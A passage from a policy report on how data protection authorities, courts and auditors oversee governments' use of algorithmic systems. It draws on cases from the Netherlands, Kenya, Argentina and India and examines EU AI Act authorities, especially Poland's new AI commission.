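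The ban also cost AMS about as much as a large fine would have, and a ban, unlike a fine, wastes work an agency has already paid for. Agencies therefore have a reason to ask whether a system is legal before they build it.

### Nationality in a Dutch risk model

The Dutch benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. One of the office's tools was a self-learning model, introduced in 2013, that used dozens of indicators to choose which applications staff should check. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Combined with other indicators, not having Dutch citizenship made a check more likely.

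The Dutch authority received a tip in April 2017 that the office might be processing applicants' second nationalities. Its investigation also covered the risk model and the office's searches for organised fraud. The authority published its report in July 2020 and imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister in November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

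That was four years and seven months after the tip. The office had removed nationality from the model three years earlier, and it finished deleting old records of second nationalities about two weeks before the authority's report. A spokesperson told the IT magazine Computable in 2020 that the authority needed more time to prepare a penalty and lacked the staff to do it. This supports what interviewees told FRA, that a lack of money slows enforcement, although the three-year delay before the report probably had other causes too.

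The minister accepted the findings, so the authority didn't need to force compliance. While the inquiry was still under way, it may have helped persuade the office to drop the indicator. But the fine on the ministry did nothing for parents the model had already selected.

Unlike Sweden's closed file on the fraud score, the decision still established that the office did not need to use nationality in this way, because less intrusive methods were available, and that doing so without an objective justification was discriminatory. Another agency that wants to use nationality in a risk model now has to contend with this ruling.

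### Courts in Kenya and Argentina

In Kenya and Argentina, the most effective challenges came from people who went to court.

Kenya began registering its population for a digital identity system, Huduma Namba, in 2019, before it had a general data protection law. Officials collected fingerprints and photographs from more than 30 million people. The system is an identity database rather than a model that scores people, but it raised the same question of whether the state had checked the risks first. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the project to continue only under a proper legal framework, and barred the government from collecting DNA or precise location data.

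The first data commissioner took office in November 2020, the same month the government began rolling out identity cards. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, challenged the rollout. In October 2021 the High Court quashed it because the government hadn't carried out the impact assessment that the new law required. The court ordered the government to complete one before going further.

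The commissioner took part in the case but had not stopped the rollout. A new office with few staff was in a weak position to confront one of the government's main projects. The lawsuit succeeded about 11 months after the rollout began, faster than any of the European authorities reached a decision, except possibly Austria's. But the next government replaced Huduma Namba with a similar system, Maisha Namba, and opponents again complained that there was no proper impact assessment. The High Court suspended the new system in December 2023 but later let it go ahead.

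In April 2019, the city of Buenos Aires, Argentina, connected street and subway cameras to a facial recognition system that compared passers-by with a national list of people wanted by the courts. That year, the software correctly matched Guillermo Ibarrola's face, but police held him for almost six days because the list wrongly linked his identity number to another man's alleged crime.

A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, sued in 2020. The judge went much further than the authorities in Sweden and Greece by ordering an inspection of the system itself. He suspended the system in April 2022 after finding signs that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people from the national identity registry. The wanted list contained only tens of thousands of people. The city denied misusing the data.

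Another judge ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the oversight its own laws required. An appeals court largely upheld the ruling in 2023 and kept the system off until the city put safeguards in place. The city's ombudsman, who also serves as its data protection authority, had not stopped the system in the year or so it ran before the pandemic.

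Judges can only rule on cases that somebody brings, and both lawsuits depended on organisations with the time and legal skill to pursue them, so these cases don't show that courts are better overseers in general. But a judge already has the power to order disclosure and punish disobedience, which a new regulator may lack in practice. In countries with a young or weak authority, giving outside groups the right to sue may protect people better than adding another clause on the commissioner's term of office.

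### India's exemption for the state

In May 2021, police in Hyderabad stopped S. Q. Masood, a local activist, told him to remove his Covid mask, and photographed him. Masood feared the picture would go into the police's facial recognition system. When the police did not explain why they had taken it, he challenged the use of the technology in the Telangana High Court, which took up the case in January 2022.

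He had no data protection authority to turn to, because India didn't have one. Parliament passed a general privacy law in 2023 that provides for a Data Protection Board, but the board would be of little help in a similar case. The law lets the central government exempt any state body it names, for reasons that include security and public order. It also lifts most duties when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect or investigate crimes. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the law's duties start 18 months later.

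Brazil's data protection law also largely excludes processing solely for public security, although it lets the authority make recommendations and ask for impact assessments. Sweden applies a separate data protection law to the police, and its regulator could not have issued a fine in the Clearview case without that law. The law's scope therefore deserves as much attention as the regulator's independence.

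### What set each case in motion

The table covers the first binding decision in each case, whether it came from an authority or a court.

| Case | What triggered it | Time from trigger to decision | Important legal features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish police, Clearview | Media reports | 1 year | Police must show that their use is lawful | Use had already stopped; court upheld the fine |
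| Greek camps | Government decision, then outside complaints and questions | About 2¼ years | Duty to assess risks and to cooperate | Systems stayed on; ministry probably did not fully comply |
| Austrian job-seeker scores | Authority's own initiative | Start date unclear; ban came before nationwide launch | Power to ban; limits on automated decisions | AMS deleted the model; courts later annulled the ban |
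| Dutch childcare benefits | Tip-off | 4 years 7 months | Power to fine ministers; ban on discriminatory processing | Office had already stopped using nationality |
| Kenyan identity cards | Lawsuit by a legal group | About 11 months after rollout | Duty to assess risks; courts can quash decisions | Rollout stopped; a similar system followed |
| Buenos Aires cameras | Lawsuit by a digital rights group | Under 2 years | Groups can sue over constitutional rights | System stayed off |
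| Hyderabad facial recognition | Lawsuit by a man whom police photographed | No decision by an authority | No authority at the time; later law exempts much policing | No authority could intervene |

Tips, press reports or complaints from outsiders played a part in almost every case. Only the Austrian authority seems to have acted without any of these, and AMS was developing its model fairly openly. No case began because a public body told its regulator that it was about to use a risky system.

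The people who sued or complained mostly objected to things they could see, such as cameras, fingerprint readers and identity cards, and risk scores are harder to notice. The Dutch inquiry began with a tip, and the Swedish inquiry into the fraud score followed press reports. An authority that wants to find scoring systems therefore needs sources inside government, or a register that agencies can't easily ignore.

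Missing impact assessments were a problem in Sweden, Greece and Kenya. This violation is relatively easy to prove, because the regulator or judge only has to ask for the document and doesn't need to understand the model. But a ministry can also fix it easily by writing a thorough assessment and continuing to use the same system, and an order that requires only better documents gives it no reason to do more.

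There is no sign in any of these cases that a minister told an authority to drop an investigation. The European authorities ruled against police, ministries and a national employment service. They struggled mainly to find out about systems in time, get information and make sure their orders changed something. The absence of visible interference could mean that their legal independence worked, or that the cases where politicians did interfere never became public.

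### The systems nobody reported

Known cases are a biased sample because an authority's failure to find a system leaves no record. If a country has 40 unlawful state systems and its authority finds ten and corrects eight, the published cases will suggest a success rate of 80%, even though the authority has corrected only 20% of the unlawful systems.

The Dutch tax office offers a rare look at a system that escaped supervision. Its staff used a tool called RAM to pick taxpayers for closer attention from 1998 until 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. They could combine personal data, including nationality, more or less as they liked, and nobody checked their choices. RAM was simpler than a self-learning model but did a similar job.

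Dutch law required the tax office to report such processing to its own data protection officer and to the national regulator, but it reported to neither. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in a letter to the responsible minister, *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025), that the tax office had evaded supervision for years. The duty to report achieved little because nobody noticed when the tax office failed to comply.

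Much of the evidence had disappeared, so the authority relied on an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG, which the ministry published in March 2025. It estimated that staff had made about 500,000 selections over 20 years. The tax office could find the results of only 1,170 of them, less than a quarter of one percent. Staff had picked people by nationality in 14 of these and by postcode in 61. The ministry promised compensation for the people it could identify, but the authority expects that only a small share of those harmed will qualify.

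The authority said a heavy penalty would have been appropriate, but it imposed none because more than seven years had passed. The tool had been out of use for seven years and about six weeks when the authority sent the letter in July 2025. The authority also took into account that the ministry had admitted its mistakes.

The discovery did lead the authority to look more closely at the systems that the tax office and customs still used. It demanded documents on six of them and went to see how each one worked. None let staff make their own risk selections, but two gave employees far too much access to personal data. One of these let 18,000 people see almost everything the tax office held on any citizen or business. The authority considered halting both immediately, but decided this would disrupt the tax office's work too much, so it asked for a plan to phase them out.

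This restraint is reasonable, since a country has to collect taxes. It also shows that a public body can come to depend so heavily on an unlawful system that no regulator is willing to switch it off. An authority has more freedom to act before launch, as in Austria, than once thousands of officials use a system every day.

In August 2025 the authority urgently asked the tax office for a plan to test its automated selection tools against Article 22, the same rule that divided the Austrian courts (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The tax office delivered the plan on time, on 1 December (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). It cooperated better than it had over RAM, although a plan is only the first step in testing the tools.

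Published statistics do little to fill the gaps. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a review of five years of AI supervision. It covers the unit that supervises multinational technology companies, and its charts divide the unit's work by year, type of technology and legal issue. They don't separate out public bodies, so they can't show how often the regulator examined AI used by the Irish state.

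The bias can also make authorities look less effective than they are. The Irish unit tries to get companies to fix problems before they launch a product, and some authorities give ministries similar advice. If a ministry drops a bad idea after a phone call, there is no fine, judgment or newspaper story for researchers to find. To estimate how much authorities miss and how much they prevent, researchers would need to take a complete list of state systems, or a random sample of agencies, and check which systems the regulator knew about.

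## Which findings transfer to AI oversight?

Until someone does that work, predictions about AI overseers have to draw mostly on older studies of other fields. Those studies help only if their results hold outside the setting that produced them, a property called external validity. Pritchett (2021), in *The Puzzles and Paradoxes of External Validity, Empirically Illustrated*, argues that the benefits of basing policy on rigorous studies depend critically on external validity.

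### A method for judging transfer

Williams (2018), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, argues that policymakers should check evidence from elsewhere against local facts. One example is a new HIV treatment that Zimbabwe introduced in 2015. It had done well in trials, and the World Health Organization recommended it for all of sub-Saharan Africa, but patients soon abandoned it in large numbers. Zimbabwean scientists had already discovered that one of its drugs causes hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe.

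That check works best when it starts from why a policy worked. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* describes a Kenyan programme that taught teenagers older men are more likely to have HIV. Pregnancies with older men fell by more than 60%, and Rwanda's government wanted to know whether to copy it. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew older men carried more risk but greatly overestimated how many men of any age had HIV. Accurate figures might have made them less careful, so the researchers advised against the programme.

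Williams's mechanism mapping applies the same reasoning step by step. The researcher lists the steps through which a policy is supposed to work, what each step requires, and whether the new setting meets that requirement. The table applies this method to a law that protects an agency's head from dismissal.

| Step | What it requires | Central bank setting interest rates | Authority overseeing a welfare model |
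|---|---|---|---|
| The law secures the head's post | Courts enforce the law in time | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| The head stops fearing ministers | Ministers have no easier way to apply pressure | The bank usually has its own income | The budget often passes through a ministry |
| The head decides differently | There is a decision to make | Rate decisions follow a schedule | Only if the authority knows about the model |
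| The decision changes the outcome | The decision takes effect | The bank carries out its own decision | The welfare agency has to obey |

The biggest differences are in the last two rows, and securing the head's post does nothing about either of them.

Mechanism mapping predicts only whether a policy will work better or worse than it did elsewhere, not by how much. If several differences pull in opposite directions, even that may be unclear. The method also relies on judgement, so someone who already likes a policy can choose steps that support it. Some researchers, including Pritchett, prefer to rely mainly on local evidence, even when it is of poor quality. For AI overseers, the nearest thing to local evidence is the handful of cases in which data protection authorities and courts challenged state systems. With so few cases, it would be wasteful to ignore the older studies.

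### Copying a law without the practice

Governments sometimes copy the form of institutions that work elsewhere but not their function. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this isomorphic mimicry. Mozambique's system for managing public money compares well with almost every other in Africa on an assessment designed by aid donors, but it averages a B for its laws and formal procedures and a C for what happens in practice. In Solomon Islands, an aid mission paid for a state-of-the-art courthouse that the courts used only twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited.

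*Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform* (Andrews, 2009), a study of 31 African countries, suggests that governments may copy only features that are visible and peripheral and that involve small groups of professionals. By that logic, a government can copy a commissioner's term of office more easily than the habit of accepting the commissioner's rulings. Bank supervision fits this pattern, since the International Monetary Fund found, according to Bank Underground, that countries comply less with supervisory independence than with any other core principle of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards.

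A government's decision to copy a rule is also poor evidence that the country needs it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that in eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, political as well as technical considerations shaped regulators' decisions on complex international banking standards. Banks in such countries tend to be small and serve the domestic market, so it is unclear whether the standards suit them.

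How a country adopts foreign law seems to affect how well its legal institutions work. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) compared 49 countries, 39 of which had taken their formal legal systems from abroad. Among those 39, legal institutions worked better where the country had adapted the law or people already knew its basic principles, and this mattered more than which European legal tradition the law came from. Colonial rule may explain part of the difference, because colonisers imposed unfamiliar law and also damaged institutions in other ways.

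Copying can still be a good start. The development think tank ODI points out that successful reforms usually involve some imitation, although governments have to fit what they copy into existing institutions. *The Rise of AI Authorities?* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) predicts that Latin American countries will do this with AI law, adopting broad statutes inspired by the EU and then reshaping them to suit local budgets and institutions. Such changes could be sensible adaptation or a way to weaken the law, and it's impossible to tell which from the statute alone.

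New bodies can also fail because governments ask too much of them too soon, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. EU privacy law already gave data protection authorities the roles of auditor, adviser, educator and ombudsman. Schütz cites a study for the European Commission that described this as too much for any single body. An AI overseer that has to cover every ministry from its first day could have the same problem.

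### Why overseeing the state's AI is different

Schütz argues that data protection authorities are a special case in the theory of regulation, which developed around agencies that supervise markets. A data protection authority also supervises the ministries, parliament and courts of the state that created it. The state gives up power to an authority that then subjects it to criticism and strict rules, so the state has an extra reason to manipulate the authority.

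Schütz called this work exploratory and did not test it. The difference is also one of degree, because governments that owned phone companies had a similar reason to want a lenient telecom regulator. State bodies that check the state are not new either. Denmark created its parliamentary ombudsman in 1955, after Sweden and Finland, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Independent Supervisory Bodies* (2024). But ombudsmen mostly criticise and recommend, while a data protection authority can order a ministry to stop a practice.

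AI also causes harm that is harder to see than inflation or high telephone charges. Statistics offices publish inflation figures, and a phone company knows what it pays for interconnection. Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 4% of honest applicants in one group and 2% in another. Each wrongly flagged person sees only their own case. To find the gap, a regulator needs to know how many honest applicants each group contains, including those the model never flagged.

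Investors can react within days to political interference with a central bank, as bond prices showed when governments appointed governors with closer political ties. People scored by a welfare system have no similarly fast way to respond, and many don't know they have been scored. Voters can punish a government more severely than bond traders can, but only once the harm is public. The Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal in 2021, almost five years after the benefits office began using nationality in its risk model.

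Security and border agencies can also refuse to explain a system on grounds of secrecy, as Greece's migration ministry did over its camps. Central banks and telecom regulators rarely have this problem. But how far an agency can rely on secrecy depends partly on the law. Germany's Federal Court of Audit can obtain secret data by stating that the data is essential to its work, according to SGI.

AI systems can also change faster than regulators can investigate them. The Greek inquiry took about two and a quarter years. If an agency updated its model every six months, an inquiry that long would span at least four updates. This has mattered less for the systems exposed so far. Sweden's fraud score ran for 12 years and the Dutch tax office's RAM tool for 20, so even a slow regulator had time to investigate. Some legal questions also stay the same after an update, such as whether an agency has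 the right to profile people at all.

### Grading five findings

In the table, "strong" means the reasons behind a finding should also apply to AI oversight. "Partial" means an important condition is missing, and "weak" means the finding is a poor guide. The grades cover only how well a finding transfers, so a finding graded "strong" can still rest on thin evidence.

| Finding | Transfer | Main reason |
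|---|---|---|
| The rule of law matters more than the statute | Strong | The overseer needs the government to obey its rulings |
| Regulators penalise public bodies less | Strong | Fines and political allies work the same way for AI |
| Legal protection modestly increases independence | Partial | It doesn't help the overseer find systems or enforce orders |
| Independence can offset state ownership | Partial | The conflict of interest exists, but there is no rival company to complain |
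| Reform works best under intermediate constraints on the executive | Weak | Voters can't punish harm they don't see |

**Rule of law.** Hanretty and Koop suggest that governments used to respecting courts extend the same tolerance to agencies that act like courts. An authority that bans a ministry's model depends on that tolerance. The rule of law was significant in all six of their statistical models, and using a different measure of it made little difference. But respect for courts doesn't help an overseer find questionable systems. Sweden and the Netherlands generally respect court rulings, yet the data protection authority in each country missed such systems for years.

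**Leniency towards public bodies.** American regulators fined public polluters less often than private ones, probably because taxpayers bear the cost of a fine and public managers have political allies. Both reasons apply equally to fining a ministry over its software. Many European countries have limited or banned privacy fines on public bodies by law. The size of the American gap is a poor guide to how leniently regulators would treat ministries, though, because most of the public facilities belonged to local governments.

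Legal protection from dismissal should make the head of an AI overseer somewhat bolder, as it seems to for other regulators. But ministers can also apply pressure by limiting an agency's resources, and protecting the head's job does little to prevent that. Schütz describes a comparison of 23 agencies in four countries by the political scientist Mark Thatcher, which found that governments generally did not use their most visible formal powers to control the agencies but did limit their resources.

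Ministers also have a weaker form of one of the usual reasons for respecting an agency's independence, which is that they can blame the agency for unpopular decisions. A minister can blame an independent energy regulator for higher bills, but an AI overseer that bans a model used in the welfare system draws attention to the minister's own mistake.

**State ownership.** Edwards and Waverman found that more independent telecom regulators reduced the advantage that governments gave to phone companies they owned. An AI overseer faces a similar conflict of interest, because the government wants the savings or arrests it expects from a system. But telecom regulators had help from rival companies that knew what they were paying, could afford lawyers and stood to gain if they won. The law also set a standard that prices should reflect costs. A jobseeker with a low score has much less information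 and money than those companies. Organisations with the right to sue, like the one in Buenos Aires, can partly take their place.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, central bank reform has little effect in countries with strong constraints on the executive, because politicians there already have to care about the harm from inflation. If that harm were hidden, the prediction would change.

Hidden harm shifts the benefit of reform towards countries with stronger constraints. In the earlier example (α = 10, β = 1, η = 10), inflation is zero under fairly strong constraints (λ = 0.5), even without reform. If the formula instead measures harmful AI use, and the public notices only a tenth of the harm, η falls to 1. The level of harmful use is then 9 without reform, and a reform that adds a penalty of ρ = 2 reduces it to 5. With no constraints (λ = 0), the same reform reduces it only from 10 to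 8.

The penalty also has to be likely enough to deter harmful use. If the overseer finds only one harmful system in ten, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 0.2, and under the same fairly strong constraints, harmful use falls only from 9 to 8.6. These numbers are an illustration, not evidence, but they suggest that finding harmful systems may matter as much as the strength of the law.

The original finding was doubtful even for inflation, since it depended on how the study classified a few countries. Jordana and Rosas, who found a different pattern among banking regulators, list the visibility of an agency's actions among the factors governments should consider before deciding how independent to make it. One part of the central bank evidence probably does carry over, because an unconstrained ruler could get around an AI oversight body as easily as Robert Mugabe got around Zimbabwe's central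 bank law.

### Limits that all the evidence shares

Most of the studies cover few countries. Hanretty and Koop studied 87 agencies, but they measured the rule of law by country, so their strongest result rests on only 17 values. Edwards and Waverman studied 15 countries. Sowerbutts presented a much larger study of bank supervision, covering 2,500 banks in 98 countries, but the number of countries still matters more than the number of banks, because banks in the same country usually have the same supervisor.

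Governments also choose whether to reform, and those willing to expose their own AI to scrutiny may be those that would have used it carefully anyway. Early comparisons would then overstate how effective AI overseers are. If scandals drive reform instead, countries with the worst systems may act first, and the comparisons would understate their overseers' effectiveness.

Measuring an AI overseer's actual independence will take time. In Western Europe, agency heads stay a little over five years on average. At that rate, only about two heads would leave a new body in its first decade, which is too few to calculate a useful turnover rate.

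Evidence on middle-income countries is especially scarce, and much of it concerns how long central bank governors stay or how many people have telephones. The state AI cases from Kenya, Argentina and India are informative, but three countries can't show what is typical. Pritchett and colleagues calculate that at its average pace since independence, Pakistan would need about 123 years to reach Singapore's level of administrative capability. The calculation assumes steady progress from zero, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that governments passing a new AI law can't count on a quick improvement in the administration that has to apply it.

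### Courts, auditors and parliaments

Courts may matter more than an independent regulator, though they need someone to bring a case. In Kenya and Buenos Aires, courts stopped the state systems when the local data protection authorities had not. The rule-of-law finding also supports relying on courts, because a judiciary that can defend people's rights against the government is one of the main components of the rule of law.

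Audit offices don't have that problem, because they can usually choose what to examine. They also tend to be larger than data protection authorities. Germany's federal audit office has about 1,050 employees, while its federal data protection authority has 301. The figures are 450 and 68 in Norway, and about 150 and about 40 in Finland. Most auditors work on public spending, so only some could examine AI, but audit offices already have access to the ministries that use it.

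SGI's experts give the top score of 10 for independence and effectiveness to audit offices in many rich democracies, including these three. Denmark's audit office examined 12 critical government IT systems and found seven insufficiently secure, and the government then proposed more money to protect them. That audit concerned security, not fairness, but it shows that auditors can choose state systems and test them without waiting for a complaint. Switzerland's audit office also has a dedicated whistleblowing service, which could alert it to systems that nobody outside government has noticed.

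Audit offices' main weakness is that they usually can't order a ministry to do anything. German ministries must either follow the Federal Court of Audit's advice or explain why they won't. Norway's government must follow up on every audit report, and parliament can hold a vote of no confidence if it doesn't. In Austria, the parliamentary majority decides what to do with audit reports and usually supports the cabinet, so auditors depend mainly on public opinion. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate had the same weakness when it criticised the fraud score.

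Auditors can also lack power over agencies where AI oversight would matter. Finland's audit office, for example, doesn't audit the country's Social Insurance Institution, the kind of agency that might use a welfare model.

Ombudsmen have had mixed results. Criticism from the Danish ombudsman normally leads to a change in practice, but the Norwegian ombudsman has warned that public bodies act on too few of its recommendations. The Danish ombudsman started only 148 of the 5,272 cases it handled in 2021 (about 3%) on its own initiative. An ombudsman who works mainly from complaints will miss many scoring systems for the same reason that data protection authorities do.

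No study directly compares the effects of audit offices, regulators and courts on state AI. On the available evidence, they would work better together than as substitutes. An audit office is well placed to find and inspect a system, and a regulator or court can issue a binding decision, which auditors can't.

Parliaments can make all these oversight bodies less dependent on one brave official by writing clearer laws. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that specific legal mandates, transparency and strict procedures can partly replace protection from dismissal. A law that bans a particular use of AI, or requires agencies to publish a list of their risk models, leaves an overseer less to decide. But someone still has to notice when an agency disobeys, and nobody did when the Dutch tax office failed to report RAM.

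## What does the evidence predict for the AI oversight bodies now being set up?

Under the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules on AI systems, are mainly responsible for spotting problems. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that check high-risk products. The Act sets two standards of independence for overseers, and the stricter one applies only to some government uses of AI.

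### The AI Act's two standards

The EU AI Act's general standard, Article 70, requires national competent authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them enough money, equipment and expert staff. Governments have to review those resources every year and report on them to the European Commission every two years. But Article 70 doesn't set a minimum term for an authority's head, limit the grounds for dismissal, or forbid a government from putting the authority inside a ministry.

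Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act sets a stricter standard for AI used in policing, border control, asylum, justice and elections. For these uses, a country must choose as the overseer either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in the EU's law on police data. Those conditions include terms of at least four years, narrow grounds for dismissal, a separate public budget, and staff who answer only to the authority's leaders. *Recital 159*, which explains the law's purpose but is not itself binding, adds that these authorities should act "with complete independence" and have access to all the personal data a system processes.

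Welfare is not on that list. The Act treats AI that public bodies use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but applies only the general standard to its overseer. A government could therefore put the overseer of a benefits model inside a ministry, but not the overseer of police facial recognition.

Nobody knows yet how strictly the Court of Justice will read Article 70. The article's wording is weaker than "complete independence", and its stated aim of keeping authorities objective applies as much to a product safety inspector as to a privacy regulator. Germany's 2010 argument that a regulator needs independence only from the bodies it supervises may therefore do better under Article 70. But even that narrow reading should bar an authority from taking orders from a ministry it supervises.

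The rules that matter most for governments' use of AI don't apply yet. The EU's amendment, *Akt zbiorczy prawa cyfrowego dotyczący AI* (2026, Polish version), postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as welfare and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, so neither set has an enforcement record. The AI Act's bans already apply, and an authority could act against a public body that broke one.

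The postponed duties could make state systems much easier to find. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires public bodies to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, with a non-public section for police and border uses. They must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. None of the cases that data protection authorities and courts have handled began with that kind of notice. But the Dutch tax office ignored a similar duty for years, so the authority will still need ways to find unregistered systems.

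### How many countries have an authority?

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name both kinds of authority, and most missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine of the 27 member states with both in place on 17 June 2026. Another 12 had partly met the requirement, and six had named neither. Poland has since passed its law, bringing the total to at least ten.

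Other counts differ slightly. Króliński (2026), in *Building a centralised national AI authority*, also found nine, using January data, but included Latvia and left out Cyprus. The Future of Life Institute lists Cyprus as complete by June and Latvia as still working from a report that only recommends authorities. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, gives a figure of eight for March, but this counts the countries on the European Commission's list of contact points. Denmark belongs in any current count because its law took effect on the day of the deadline, and lists that show it as undecided are out of date.

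The table sorts countries by lead authority, based on the institute's descriptions and Poland's new law. Many countries also give some of the work to other regulators.

| Lead authority | Both authorities named | Incomplete, proposed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Belgium, Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Minister, or a body inside or attached to a ministry | Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Poland | France, Spain |
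| Data protection authority | None | Luxembourg, Netherlands (jointly with another body) |
| Other | Italy (cybersecurity agency), Malta (digital innovation authority) | Latvia (consumer protection centre), Slovakia (digital integrity office) |

Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not settled on a lead authority by June. Ireland planned to hand its minister's coordinating role to a new National AI Office in August 2026.

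None of the ten countries put its data protection authority in charge, although Denmark and Malta gave theirs a smaller role. Data protection authorities have the most experience of ruling against the state, but they are short of staff and already have to handle every privacy complaint.

Telecom regulators are the most popular choice for AI oversight. They have engineers, and some have experience ruling against state-owned companies. EU telecom law also protects their heads from arbitrary dismissal. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that Spain could not end the terms of two officials at its telecom regulator early merely because it was merging the agency with others. A government that gives AI oversight to such a body gets those protections without writing new ones. But the body will have little experience judging how a welfare office or a police force treats people.

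### Poland's commission moves into the ministry

Poland is the best-documented case of a government designing an AI overseer and then weakening the design. Króliński followed the bill through its drafts. In September 2025 the digital ministry proposed a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) to make decisions and a separate office to do its daily work. The office would have had 100 staff by 2027, and the plan would have cost 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years.

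The finance ministry objected that the AI Act didn't require a new agency. It first suggested giving the work to a unit of the digital ministry, and later proposed putting the commission inside the telecom regulator. In November the digital ministry sent the cabinet's standing committee one version of the bill with the separate office and one without, and the committee chose the one without.

| | September 2025 draft | February 2026 draft |
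|---|---|---|
| Who does the daily work | Separate office | Unit of the digital ministry |
| Planned staff by 2027 | 100 | 70 |
| Cost over ten years | 448 million złoty | 278 million złoty |

The cost fell by 38% and the planned staff by 30%, so spending per employee would be about 11% lower. That makes it harder to hire specialists, and the digital ministry had named a shortage of them as a risk.

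Control over staff changed even later. The January 2026 draft gave the commission's chair sole authority over the ministry staff who work for the commission. By late February, the draft gave that authority to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. It still declared those staff independent when they supervise AI, but the ministry decides on their careers. In 2012, the EU's top court ruled against Austria over a similar arrangement in its chancellery.

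A staff of 70 is sizeable by current standards. Spain's AI agency had about 30 people in mid-2025, and the EU's AI Office has more than 125 for the whole single market, many of whom don't work on enforcement. But the Polish unit has to cover every sector in a country of about 37 million people. Norway's data protection authority has almost as many employees for less than a sixth of that population.

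### What parliament has done since

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 11 June 2026, and the Senate, the upper house, proposed changes two weeks later. One change, in the Senat's *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), gave the Senate a month to decide whether to consent to dismissing the chair, so the government can't remove the chair alone. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the Sejm accepted some of the Senate's changes on 3 July, and the law excludes national defence.

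The president signed the law on 24 July. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), the commission's chair serves five years and sits with two deputies and four members. The competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecom regulator choose the four members. Giving these choices to four outside bodies makes it harder for one minister to fill the commission with allies.

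Poland's data protection authority doesn't choose a member of the commission. Its head, Mirosław Wróblewski, had written to the Sejm about the bill's effect on his authority's powers and independence. The law, published in the official journal Dziennik Ustaw, makes the commission the market surveillance authority for AI systems. If that includes police and border uses, as Króliński's description of the commission as the sole authority implies, Poland has a legal problem, because the stricter standard requires staff who answer only to the authority and the commission's staff work for a ministry.

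The choice of the first chair of Poland's AI commission was more open than it might have been. Either the Sejm's speaker or 35 deputies could nominate a candidate (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, 2026). In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations asked for a published list of candidates and a public hearing. The Senate held a hearing but had only one candidate to question, Pamela Krzypkowska.

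Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reports that 271 deputies voted for Krzypkowska on 18 September, 24 voted against and 140 abstained. She had been a director in the digital ministry, where she was responsible for PLLuM, the national language model, and for carrying out the AI policy she had helped write. Before that she worked at Microsoft.

Her experience building AI systems should make her better at inspecting them, and few deputies voted against her, which suggests that few saw her as a partisan choice. Ioannidou and colleagues would count her ministry job as a political tie, though their test is loose. The more specific worry is that complaints may concern projects she used to run, and that the staff investigating them work for her former ministry.

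The commission has held its first meeting, according to KRiBSI, and opened online services for complaints and for companies that want a ruling on how the law applies to them. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that Krzypkowska told the hearing that early inspections would cover emotion recognition at work and apps that create fake nude images. She also wants to check the labelling of deepfakes. None of these plans singles out the state, but this is weak evidence of caution towards it, since the rules on high-risk state systems don't apply until December 2027 and the planned inspections target serious harms.

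### Why governments choose ministries

Governments have three main reasons for running AI oversight from a ministry: it is cheap, experts are scarce, and somebody has to coordinate the other regulators.

Cost decided the Polish case against a separate office, but it doesn't fully explain why the staff went to the digital ministry. A separate office needs its own managers, accountants and building, which a ministry already has. That is a fair argument in a country where the new body may have few cases in its first years. But the finance ministry's second proposal, to use the telecom regulator, would also have saved money and kept the staff out of the digital ministry.

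Poland's digital ministry argued that the country has too few AI specialists to staff a team in every regulator, and that public bodies would bid against each other for them. This is a good reason to have one authority, and Króliński notes that economists have made the same case for single financial supervisors. But it isn't a reason to put that authority in a ministry. A single team can also lose detailed knowledge of each sector. When Norway used the same examiners for banks and insurers, the loss of expertise outweighed the gain in consistency.

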